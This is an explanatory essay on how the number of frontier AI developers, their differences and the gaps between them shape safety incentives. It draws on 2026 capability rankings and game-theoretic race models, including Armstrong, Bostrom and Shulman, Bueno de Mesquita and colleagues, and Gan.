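# How the number, differences and relative strength of AI developers shape safety practice

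## What the structure of the AI industry is

A few companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Each decides for itself how long to test a new model, how closely to guard it and whether to hold it back. Each also watches the others, because a rival may release first during an extra month of testing. Safety may therefore depend on how many companies do this work and whether they are level or one is far ahead.

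A *developer* is a company or other body that trains its own general-purpose models rather than building products on somebody else's. The *frontier* is the highest level of capability that any developer has reached at a given time. *Industry structure* means the number of developers, their differences, and their relative capabilities. Economists have long described industries in roughly these terms, and the political scientist Kenneth Waltz used "structure" in a related sense for how power is spread among states.

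*Safety practice* is what a developer does to reduce harm from its models. Much of it is routine work the public doesn't see, such as testing for dangerous abilities or protecting a model's files from theft. Some of it directly reduces sales. In November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 with Claude Mythos 5.2, the same model with fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic sells Mythos 5.2 only to organisations that pass its verification programmes and to some enterprise customers. OpenAI keeps GPT-6 Cyber for approved security customers. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser during testing. A developer can also stop training, as OpenAI and Anthropic each did with part of their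 work in the summer of 2026.

### Measuring structure

The simplest way to measure the number of AI developers is to count those near the frontier. A count ignores differences in size, so economists often prefer the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares. Five equal firms give 5 × 0.2² = 0.2. If one firm holds 60% of the market and four hold 10% each, the index is 0.36 + 0.04 = 0.4. The reciprocal of 0.4 is 2.5, so this market is as concentrated as one with 2.5 equal firms. The index is less useful for safety questions because market share tracks revenue, and a developer that gives its model away may have almost no market share but still add to the danger.

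Developers differ in several ways (*differentiation*), and no single number measures them all. One difference is price. By TecAdmin's figures, Anthropic and OpenAI both charge $8 per million input tokens (the word fragments a model reads) for their top models, while the Chinese company Alibaba charges $1.50 for its own. Developers also differ in whether they publish their models' parameters, who their customers are, and how cautious they are.

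The *capability gap* is the difference in capability between two developers, usually the leader and the next. The most convenient measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, which combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. Epoch AI set the scale arbitrarily, giving Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet of June 2024 a score of 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025 a score of 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a developer seven points behind the leader is about half a year behind.

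### Two developers and a payoff table

Game theory describes how rivals affect each other's choices. In this invented example, developers A and B share a market worth 100. If they go at the same speed, they split it evenly. If only one goes fast, it gets 80 and the other gets 20. Each developer that goes fast also adds 20 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe in which each would lose 100, so it lowers both developers' expected payoffs by 20. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

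| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 50, 50 | 0, 60 |
| **A is fast** | 60, 0 | 10, 10 |

A *best response* is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other does. If B is careful, A gets 60 from speed and 50 from care. If B is fast, A gets 10 from speed and nothing from care. Speed is therefore A's best response either way, and by symmetry it is B's too. A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of choices in which everyone is playing a best response, so nobody gains by changing only their own choice. The only one in this table is for both developers to be fast, which gives each of them 10, although each would get 50 if both were careful.

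This happens because each company ignores the danger its speed creates for the other. If A goes fast, it gains 30 in sales and bears 20 in added danger, for a net gain of 10. But its speed also adds 20 in danger for B. An *externality* is a harm or benefit that falls on someone other than the person who causes it. The danger that one developer's speed creates for others, and that the developer does not count, is a *hazard externality*. If A did count it, going fast would add 40 in danger for 30 in sales, and A would choose care. The public would also bear some danger, which the table does not include.

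In models that run over time, *hazard* is the rate at which a catastrophe occurs, given that it has not yet happened. With a constant hazard of *h* per year, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe for *t* years is e^(−ht), so a hazard of 2% a year gives about an 82% chance of avoiding one for ten years.

The equilibrium can change if the numbers do. If speed added 40 points of danger instead of 20, each developer would lose more from going fast than the 30 it could win, and both would be careful out of self-interest. The same would happen if customers were so loyal that speed shifted only 10 points of the market. What a developer gains by hurrying therefore depends on how many rivals it has, how close they are and how easily customers move between them.

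### The developers at the end of 2026

Three American companies released new flagship models within ten days in November 2026. TecAdmin lists Anthropic's Fable 5.2 on 9 November, three models in Google's Gemini 4 family between 10 and 18 November, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* (Parekh, 2026) reported that by 26 November the best public models of Anthropic and OpenAI both scored about 174 on Epoch AI's index. The trend Epoch fitted in September predicted 168.6 for that date, with a 90% interval ending just under 175, so both companies were near the top of the expected range.

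Parekh calls this "a two-horse race", but it looked less like one on another composite score, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on that index in late October. When Fable 5.2 passed it with 65 points, Carbon was second with 60 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was fourth with 57, according to *Anthropic представила Claude Fable 5.2 и Mythos 5.2* (2026), a Russian-language report that cites CNBC. The comparison somewhat overstates Google's position because OpenAI had not yet released GPT-6.2. Still, whether Google counts as a leader or a follower depends partly on which index is used.

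The fullest list of the other developers is Epoch AI's table of 1 September 2026. Its US developers include Elon Musk's xAI, Meta, Thinking Machines and the chip maker NVIDIA. Its Chinese developers are Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Z.ai and MiniMax. The highest-scoring European model is Medium 3.5, which the French company Mistral released in April 2026. It scored 142.5, about the same as OpenAI's o1 from sixteen months earlier. ByteDance, Tencent and Xiaomi are not in the table, but this is weak evidence about their strength because Epoch only scores models that have results on at least four benchmarks.

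How far China trails the United States depends heavily on whether the gap is measured in test scores or time. Caixin Global (2026), citing Stanford University's AI Index, reported a 2.7% performance gap between the top American and Chinese models, or near parity. An Epoch AI analysis that predates most models of 2026 found that American developers had built every frontier model since 2023 and that Chinese models had trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. Both findings can be true, because a percentage gap in test scores doesn't show how long the last few points take to gain. On 1 September the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, was 5.2 points behind the leader on Epoch's index, or between four and five months at the usual pace of progress.

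### How long a lead lasts

OpenAI's GPT-4 held first place on the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. Epoch AI found that the next longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year...* adds that the lead has changed 17 times since February 2024, with a median time in first place of about seven weeks.

Those figures count models, but a company that replaces its own best model keeps its lead. In Epoch AI's table, thirteen reasoning models (those trained to work through a problem before they answer) set the record in turn between September 2024 and September 2026, yet the leading company changed only five times. OpenAI led three times, for about six or seven months each. Google led between those periods, for 16 days in the spring of 2025 and for 23 days late that year. Anthropic took the lead on 9 June 2026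 with Claude Fable 5.

Even that last change depends on a very small difference in scores. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced the finding on GPT-4 in July. In the table behind that finding, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 161.0, so Anthropic had not taken the lead. By September, Fable 5 was ahead by 162.5 to 161.7, although neither model had changed. Epoch AI fits all scores jointly, so new test results can change old scores, and the two models' 90% intervals overlap almost entirely.

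Public scores also leave out whatever a company doesn't release. Parekh describes an unreleased OpenAI model that, by OpenAI's own measurements, predicts text better than GPT-6.2 Astra. Withholding a model is itself a safety practice, and a developer that withholds its best work will look further behind than it is.

### How far open-weight models trail

An *open-weight* model is one whose parameters the developer publishes, so that anyone can download, run and alter it. After publication, the developer cannot recall the model or limit it to vetted users. The lag of open-weight models behind closed ones therefore determines how long the leading companies can keep a capability out of general circulation by restricting it.

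Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put this lag at about three months in October 2025. For the first months of 2026, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months, or 8 points. At 14 points a year, 8 points should be nearly seven months. The figures differ because new models raise the frontier in jumps, so there are several ways to date when it was at the follower's current score. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01, describes three: using the date of the next frontier model above the follower's score, using the date of the next one below, or fitting smooth lines and comparing those.

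A lag in months means little unless the reader knows how it was measured, because different methods give different results. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.0 in Epoch AI's September table. It lagged by five months if measured from the first frontier model to score higher, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and by more than six months if measured from the last to score lower, GPT-5 Pro. Epoch's trend line passed 151 at the end of August 2025, which gives a lag of seven and a half months.

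The gap between open-weight and closed models also depends on the skill being measured. On cybersecurity, Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, trailed the best closed models by six to seven months. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested the earlier GLM-5.2 and put its lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for older open-weight models. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged GLM-5.2 probably the strongest open-weight model on cyber tasks at its release, but significantly weaker than the best closed American models. Epoch AI also notes evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them to benchmarks more aggressively, so general indexes may overstate these models' capability. Developers of open-weight models can also catch up in capability without becoming as cautious as their closed rivals.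 The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* makes that complaint, and reports that the White House's voluntary reviews of frontier models for cyber risk do not so far seem to cover open ones.

### Why the number of developers has no single answer

The number of frontier developers depends on how close to the leader a company has to be to count as one. The table below applies four cut-offs to scores that Epoch AI published in September 2026, using each developer's best model released by the date shown.

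| Distance from the best model | Time at 14 points a year | Developers, 1 September 2025 | Developers, 1 September 2026 | Who joins the 2026 count at this distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | under a month | 1 | 2 | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| 7 points | half a year | 5 | 6 | Moonshot, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, xAI |
| 14 points | a year | 7 | 10 | DeepSeek, Meta, Z.ai, Thinking Machines |
| 20 points | 17 months | 10 | 13 | MiniMax, NVIDIA, Mistral |

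So the industry had two, six or thirteen developers, depending on how they are counted. The counts are also uncertain, because DeepSeek and Meta miss the half-year cutoff by a third of a point, far less than the uncertainty in their scores. All four counts rose over the year, which suggests *fragmentation*, the division of the industry among more developers, though wider coverage by Epoch may account for some of the rise. Rankings within the group changed even more, with Anthropic moving from fifth in September 2025 to first a year later.

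Distance from the leader is a natural measure of competition for customers, since buyers compare what is on sale today. But if a model becomes dangerous at some fixed level of ability, the relevant measure is the number of developers that have passed that level, which grows even when the leader pulls away. When GPT-5 reached 150 on the index in August 2025, OpenAI was the only developer at that level. Thirteen months later, ten developers had a model that scored at least 150. A model can also be used to do harm without being close to the frontier. In October 2026, Epoch AI's researchers used GLM-5.3, which was half a year behind on cyber skills, to attack Firefox through security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. Epoch AI reported that the model produced working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

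## The basic race model and the effect of adding a developer

The payoff table above has two equal developers who choose between care and speed. To show the effect of adding developers, a model has to allow for more than two and let them differ in ability. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, presents a model that does both. It is a *race model*, in which competitors trade safety for a better chance of arriving first, and much later work builds on it.

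### The set-up

In the model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability *c* is a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

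A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the *enmity* between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins safely, and at *e* = 1 a rival's safe win is as bad for it as a disaster. A team can have a high *e* without being hostile to its rivals, for example if it is a company that expects to go bankrupt if it comes second.

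Complete safety always lowers a team's score by one point, so μ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If μ is 0.1, the weakest possible team can overtake the strongest by giving up slightly more than a tenth of its safety. If μ is 5, a team that is far behind cannot catch up even by dropping every precaution. Armstrong and colleagues did not estimate μ or *e* for real developers, so all the numbers below are illustrative.

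### How the gap sets the leader's safety

Suppose that every team knows every other team's capability. Call the most capable team the leader and the next one the runner-up, and let Δ be the capability gap between them. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake it only by choosing a safety level below *s* − Δ. The payoffs, which Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, write out in full, give the runner-up two options:

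- If it stays behind, the leader wins and the runner-up expects (1 − *e*)*s*.
- If it undercuts, it wins with a safety level just under *s* − Δ, which is also its expected payoff.

Undercutting brings no gain if *s* − Δ ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*. This simplifies to *es* ≤ Δ, or *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The leader's payoff from winning is *s*, so the leader chooses the highest safety level that does not lose it the race, which is Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ/*e* is greater than 1.

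This is the formula in *Racing to the Precipice*. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) derives it again as a limiting case of a more general model. It also shows that the runner-up chooses a safety level of (1 − *e*) times the leader's. When Δ is smaller than *e*, that choice makes the two scores equal, so the leader would lose if it were any more careful.

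With a gap of 0.2 and *e* = 1, a leader that began at full safety would lose to a runner-up at just under 0.8. The leader would then have to cut its own safety, giving the runner-up a reason to cut again. The cuts end when the runner-up has no precautions left and the leader is at 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. If *e* is 0.5, the cuts end with the leader at 0.4, because the runner-up then expects 0.2 whether it stays behind (0.5 × 0.4) or undercuts (0.4 − 0.2).

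### What an extra team changes

Teams in third place or lower have a larger gap to close, so undercutting is even less attractive to them than to the runner-up. They have no effect on the leader's choice. The number of teams therefore matters only because it affects the gap between the top two.

On average, *n* random capabilities divide the range from 0 to μ into *n* + 1 equal pieces, so the expected gap between the top two is μ/(*n* + 1). If *e* and μ are both 1, the leader's safety equals the gap. The leader's expected safety is then 1/3 with two teams and 1/6 with five, and the chance of disaster rises from 67% to 83%. The paper's general risk formula, 1 − μ/(*e*(*n* + 1)) for μ less than *e*, gives the same values at μ = *e* = 1.

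Each additional team adds less risk than the one before. The second team adds the most, because a team with no rivals has no reason to cut back on safety. A third team raises the risk by 8 percentage points and a sixth by only about 2.

These are averages, and a particular entrant may change nothing. If a sixth team joins five others and draws its capability from the same range, there is a two-in-three chance that it ranks third or lower, which leaves the risk unchanged. An entrant that ranks first or second can raise or lower the risk. Suppose *e* = 1 and two teams have capabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, so the leader's safety level is 0.1. An entrant at 0.45 cuts this to 0.05, but an entrant at 0.9 takes the lead by 0.4 and raises it to 0.4. Entry still raises the risk on average, because the top two teams tend to be closer in capability when there are more teams.

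By this logic, the total number of developers is a poor guide to danger. A developer 20 points behind the leader on Epoch AI's index makes no difference in the model, but the arrival of a second developer within one point of the top matters a great deal. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging mergers, whose effect also depends on the gap between the top two teams. If the leader absorbs the runner-up, that gap widens to the leader's distance from the third team. A merger of two trailing teams has no effect unless it moves them into the top two.

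### What the teams know

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know less. In the *no-information* case, where a team doesn't know even its own capability, all *n* teams choose the same safety level, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. Armstrong and colleagues thought this case was close to the position of AI researchers in 2013, who knew their resources but not how hard the problem was.

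If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *se* more to it than a rival's win, so its expected payoff rises by *se*ε/μ. But it also runs an extra risk ε in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway, which reduces its expected payoff by ε/*n*. The gain and loss are equal when *s* = μ/(*en*), so this is the equilibrium safety level, up to a maximum of 1.

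In the *private-information* case, each team knows its own capability *x* but nobody else's. The equilibrium safety level is *x*/(*e*(*n* − 1) + 1), again capped at 1. Weaker teams take more risk because they can expect to win only if their rivals are weak too.

The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity and μ | Teams | No information | Private information | Public information |
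|---|---|---|---|---|
| *e* = 1, μ = 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| *e* = 0.5, μ = 1 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| *e* = 0.5, μ = 5 | 2 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| | 5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |

Complete ignorance is always the safest case, but public information can be safer than private information, as in the middle rows of the table. Armstrong and colleagues say this in the body of the paper. The paper's best-known claim, stated in its abstract, is therefore only partly right in saying that the danger increases the more teams know about each other's capabilities and their own.

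When skill matters a great deal (large μ), public information is more dangerous than private information. With private information, the winner takes risks only if its own capability is low. Since the most capable team wins, every team's capability must then be low, and with n teams the chance of that shrinks roughly as 1/μⁿ. With public information, the winner takes risks if the top two teams are close in capability, and the chance of that shrinks only as 1/μ.

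The table also contains two exceptions to the rule that more teams mean more danger. In one of them, the private-information case with μ = 5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to about 1%, because the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two. Armstrong and colleagues considered whether splitting teams up could make a race safer. They thought it would help only in very specific situations, and the new teams would somehow have to forget what they knew of each other's abilities.

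The other exception is in the no-information column. By Armstrong and colleagues' formula, every team chooses full safety as long as *n* is no more than μ/*e*, so adding a team within that limit does not increase the danger. This contradicts their statement that extra teams strictly increase it. With *e* = 0.5 and μ = 5, there is no risk with up to ten teams, and an eleventh raises it to 9%.

### Changing the stakes

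In all three cases the danger falls when μ rises or *e* falls. Armstrong and colleagues saw little chance of changing μ, because it depends mostly on the technology, but they suggested favouring lines of research in which skimping on safety gains little. They were more hopeful about lowering enmity through shared discoveries, joint projects and agreement on common aims.

Bova and colleagues add a way to lower enmity with money: a *windfall clause*, under which developers pledge a share of any extremely large profits from AI to good causes. Losing is then less bad for a team, because it values some of what the winner's money pays for. If enmity (*e*) is 1 and the winner gives away half the prize to causes that every team values as highly as its own profits, the effective enmity falls to 0.5. A leader with a gap of 0.2 can then double its safety from 0.2 to 0.4. If the teams cared nothing for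 the causes, the pledge would not change their choices, because it would shrink the winner's reward without making losing any less bad.

### How much depends on the assumptions

When Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) published the model in *AI & Society*, they added a sentence to the abstract saying that its practical lessons depend on whether the results hold in more realistic models. The results depend heavily on several of the model's assumptions.

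The model's most questionable assumption is that the highest score wins for certain, however small the lead. *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, a forum post from 2018, traces the race to the bottom to this assumption. A team just behind the leader can go from certain defeat to certain victory by giving up a little safety, so the cut is nearly always worth making. If a small cut improves the odds only slightly, the choice is less one-sided. Suppose a cut lowers a team's chance of a safe outcome by 1% and raises its chance of winning by 2%, both relative to their current levels. By the post's formula, the cut benefits the team only if a rival's victory is worth less than half as much to it as its own.

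A commenter on the post argued that the model's winner-take-all payoff also explains why ignorance looks so safe in it, because teams that don't know how much safety they would have to give up to win have less reason to cut it. The commenter doubted that more information would do much harm in practice, because real developers are already unsure who will win and can still make money in second place.

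In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, a higher score makes a team more likely to win but doesn't guarantee it. A team with a lead of *d* in score wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*md*)), where *m* is the *decisiveness* of the race. A lead of 0.1 gives a 62% chance of winning if *m* is 5 and over 99% if *m* is 50. As *m* approaches zero, winning becomes a matter of luck and nobody cuts safety. In the original model *m* is infinite, so any lead guarantees a win. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is riskier than private information only when *m* is large.

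That extreme is a poor description of the industry today. Anthropic and OpenAI both restrict access to their strongest cybersecurity models, even though they are level on Epoch AI's index and the race model, read literally, predicts that both would drop every precaution. A company that comes second with a new AI model loses some sales, but the race continues. The race model may fit better if one developer comes close to a breakthrough that the others could never match.

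Teams in the model also choose their safety level once and cannot react to each other afterwards. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, point out that such a model cannot address whether developers would notice a rival stopping and stop too. In their model, two firms keep advancing until each decides to stop for good, and both earn profits throughout instead of competing for a single prize. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) lets firms change speed at any moment. *To regulate or not* (2019) divides the race into rounds and shares out the market in each one. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, states can wait to deploy a technology until they know how to make it less risky.

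The result that only the top two teams matter depends on the assumption that all teams have the same enmity. If enmities differ, the leader has to deter each rival separately, and a rival with gap Δ and enmity *e* limits the leader's safety to Δ/*e*. For example, if the runner-up is 0.2 behind with an enmity of 0.5, the leader can have a safety level of 0.4. A third team that is 0.3 behind with an enmity of 1 would lower that limit to 0.3. So an extra developer well behind the front can increase the danger if it has more to lose from a rival's victory.

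*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) allows for such differences indirectly. Its players get 1 for winning, 0 for losing and −*d* in a disaster, where *d* can vary between players. On the scale used here, a player's enmity is 1/(1 + *d*), so a player that would lose more in a disaster has less reason to race.

Finally, only the winner's safety counts. Armstrong and colleagues justify this by saying that a team whose AI causes a disaster first has, in effect, won the race. Some recent work keeps this assumption, including *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), where companies choose between safe and unsafe development in every round but only the winner faces the accumulated risk of a setback. The assumption makes less sense if a losing developer's tests or earlier models can also do serious harm. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's safety count too, the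 teams become less careful, because each bears the full burden of its own precautions but gets only part of the benefit. With two teams, no information, *e* = μ = 1 and no luck, their formula gives a safety level of 1/2 when only the winner's safety counts and 1/4 when the winner's and loser's count equally.

Jensen and colleagues also consider the case in which every developer can cause a disaster, so an extra developer adds risk even if it never comes near the lead. In the original model, a new developer takes no staff or computing power from the teams already racing. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which the industry has a fixed pool of resources, and splitting it among more developers shifts spending from safety to speed.

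## Adding a developer when resources and danger are shared

Unlike new teams in the basic race model, developers entering the real industry hire researchers away from their rivals, bid for the same chips, and can do harm with their models whether or not they lead. The effect of adding a developer therefore depends on whether its entry leaves unchanged the industry's total resources, each developer's computing power, or the danger each developer creates.

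### A fixed pool of resources

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm splits its scarce resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while putting more into safety makes AGI less likely to cause a catastrophe but delays its arrival. When more firms divide a fixed pool of resources, a larger share of the pool goes to speed, and AGI, if it arrives, is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

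An invented example, simpler than their model, shows why. Each of *n* developers puts a share *x* of its resources into speed and the rest into safety. Its chance of reaching AGI in any month is proportional to what it spends on speed. If it gets there first, the chance of a catastrophe is *x*. Winning safely is worth 1, a rival's safe win is worth 0, and a catastrophe costs every developer 1. A developer that chooses *x* while its rivals all choose *y* then expects

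[*x*(1 − 2*x*) − (*n* − 1)*y*²] / [δ + *x* + (*n* − 1)*y*]

Here δ measures impatience. It is the discount rate divided by the rate at which a developer would reach AGI if it spent everything on speed. Setting the derivative with respect to *x* to zero, and then *y* = *x*, gives the equilibrium:

(3*n* − 1)*x*² − (*n* − 1 − 4δ)*x* − δ = 0

Suppose that developers discount the future at 10% a year, and that the whole pool of resources, spent on speed, would produce AGI in a year on average. A single developer that owns the pool spends 14% of it on speed. Two developers sharing it spend 22%, three spend 25% and five spend 27%. A lone developer gains from speed only by getting the prize sooner, while a developer with rivals also gains by taking the prize from them. This second gain grows with the number of rivals, because more of the prize would otherwise go to them.

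### Racing for something with negative expected value

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that above a critical market size, the expected value of AGI turns from positive to negative for every firm, yet they all race.

In the invented example, the critical size is three developers. When AGI arrives, each developer has a 1/*n* chance of having won, so its expected payoff is (1 − *x*)/*n* − *x*. This is 0.17 with two developers sharing the pool, zero with three, and −0.13 with five. Each of the five would prefer that nobody built AGI. But if one of them dropped out and the others carried on as before, its expected payoff would be −0.27, because it would still suffer any catastrophe and could no longer win. Dziuda gave the same explanation to UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, saying that a catastrophe affects firms whether or not they are in the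 market, so they may as well take part and hope to win.

The critical size depends on how bad a catastrophe would be for the developers themselves. If the harm to them is *D* times the value of winning, the critical size in the example is 2 + 1/*D*. At *D* = 0.25, that is six developers. At *D* = 10, it is barely more than two, so three developers would already be racing for something that each expected to regret. Greater fear of a catastrophe makes developers more careful, but it also lowers the critical size, so their number is more likely to exceed it.

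*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a separate model with a "suicide region", in which competition forces firms to invest and deploy as fast as possible even though they expect a loss. The paper rejects the idea from nuclear deterrence that players will hold back if the shared catastrophe is large enough. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* reaches a more hopeful conclusion for two firms, because in its model a high enough hazard rules out perpetual racing.

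Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but they reduce the danger when the number of developers is below the critical size and increase it when the number is above. In the example, giving every developer ten times the resources (a fall in δ from 1 to 0.1) cuts the chance of a catastrophe from 24% to 21% with two developers, leaves it at 25% with three, and raises it from 27% to 28% with five.

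Impatience explains the difference. When there are two developers, they expect to gain from AGI, so they dislike waiting and trade some safety for an earlier date. Extra resources shorten the wait, which gives them less reason to make that trade. When there are five, they expect to lose from AGI, so they welcome delay, which makes them a little more cautious. With extra resources, the same amount of caution causes less delay, so they have less reason to be cautious.

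Limits on computing power are therefore a less certain remedy than they seem. Dziuda told UChicago Harris that taxing or restricting resources isn't always the answer, and that governments could limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain. Applying this advice requires knowing which side of the cutoff an industry is on. Nobody has measured that for AI, and in the invented example, changing a single assumption about losses moves the cutoff a long way.

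### When each developer keeps its own computing power

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan assumes instead that each developer keeps its own computing power when another enters, so the industry's total grows. Gan models a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses one share of its computing power to spend on capability research for the whole period. A fixed 5% goes to safety research, and the rest goes to serving customers.

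In this model, slowing down lowers the hazard because safety researchers learn more before each new level of capability, but it also lengthens the world's exposure to models that are already dangerous. Gan calls the net reduction in cumulative hazard from one more month of delay the *value of a month*. Cumulative hazard is the hazard rate added up over time, so a value of 1% a month means that a month's delay lowers cumulative hazard by 0.01.

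A developer accepts a further month of delay only if the value of that month is at least as high as a certain hurdle. Five quantities determine the hurdle:

- *N* is the number of developers.
- *r* is the monthly discount rate, which Gan sets at 0.25%.
- *B* is what each developer's business is worth if there is no catastrophe.
- Π is an extra prize for whichever developer becomes the commercial leader. Gan sets it at three times *B*.
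- κ is the sensitivity of the contest to arrival dates. Each month of head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by e^κ. Gan uses 0.075, so a month improves the odds by about 8%.

Suppose three developers are level and one of them arrives a month earlier. Its chance of winning the prize rises by κ × 1/3 × 2/3, or 1.67 percentage points, which is worth 0.05*B* if the prize is 3*B*. Its total stake is 2*B*, the business plus a one-in-three chance of the prize, so it gains 2.5%. Discounting adds 0.25%, for a total gain of 2.75%. Speeding up also adds danger. Gan assumes at first that each developer's frontier accounts for a third of the industry's hazard, so a developer that speeds up alone adds a third of the danger that all three would add together. It therefore slows down only if the value of a month is at least three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%.

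For any number of developers, the gain from arriving a month sooner is *r* + κ(*N* − 1)Π/[*N*(Π + *N·B*)], and the cost is 1/*N* of the value of a month. Setting them equal and multiplying by *N* gives the hurdle:

*N·r* + κ(*N* − 1)Π/(Π + *N·B*)

Both terms rise with *N*. The first rises because each developer counts a smaller fraction of the hazard, which is the hazard externality, and the second because there are more rivals to take the prize from. Under a common rule that moves every developer together, no developer gains on another and the industry counts all of the hazard, so the hurdle is just *r*.

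| | Hurdle, per month | Computing power for research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two developers | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three developers | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four developers | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

A fifth developer changes nothing, because four already put everything except the fixed safety share into research.

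These numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates. Gan takes the 18 months, the 75% and the three companies from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then picks κ so that three racing developers choose a 50% research share, which makes the row for three developers an input and only the other rows results. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the gap between racing and a common rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21.

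The strength of the contest, κ, matters about as much as the number of developers. If κ is half as large, three developers put 8% of their computing power into research and the chance of a catastrophe is 49%, slightly less than with two developers at the original κ. If κ is twice as large, three developers go as fast as four do at the original κ. If customers switch easily to whichever model is best that month, a head start is worth little in the long run, so an extra rival does less harm.

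Neither the contest nor the hazard externality alone produces such a fast race. Without the contest, three developers would put 0.33% of their computing power into research, and the chance of a catastrophe would be 12%. If the contest remained but each developer counted all the hazard from its own research, they would use 3.1% and face a 33% chance. The two effects multiply because a developer that counts only a third of the danger gives three times the relative weight to everything it gains from speed, including the prize. How much of the gap between racing and a common rule is due to the contest therefore depends on which effect is removed first. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap, while removing it after the externality closes 39%.

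The ranking in the table also requires that a month be worth more when research is faster. This condition fails if the takeoff is short. If a full-speed takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, no value of κ leads three developers to settle on a 50% research share. If safety researchers learned nothing with time, delay would only prolong the exposure, so even developers under a common rule would not slow down.

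### When each developer adds its own danger

Gan's first assumption about danger is convenient but odd. If four developers research at the same pace as three did, total hazard stays the same, so each of the original three must have become less dangerous when the fourth arrived. Gan makes this assumption to isolate the effect on incentives, and then considers the case in which each frontier has a fixed hazard of its own. The hurdle becomes

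3*r* + 3κ(1 − 1/*N*)Π/(Π + *N·B*)

where the 3s come from setting each frontier's hazard at the level it has in a three-developer industry. The first term no longer depends on *N*, because a newcomer doesn't dilute the danger that a developer's own research creates. The second term first rises and then falls. More rivals mean more to take, but they also mean that each developer's chance of the prize is a smaller part of what it stands to lose.

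With Gan's numbers, the hurdle is 7.5% a month for two developers, 8.3% for three, 8.0% for four and 7.5% again for five. From the fourth entrant onwards, each developer races a little less hard, but the industry as a whole still becomes more dangerous because there are more frontiers. Each developer chooses the same research share when there are five as when there are two, so five create two and a half times the cumulative hazard. Gan's other results imply that the chance of a catastrophe is between about 40% and 60% with two developers and between about 72% and 90% with five. Gan finds that total risk rises with each developer added, from one to five, but calculates this for only one set of numbers and does not prove it in general.

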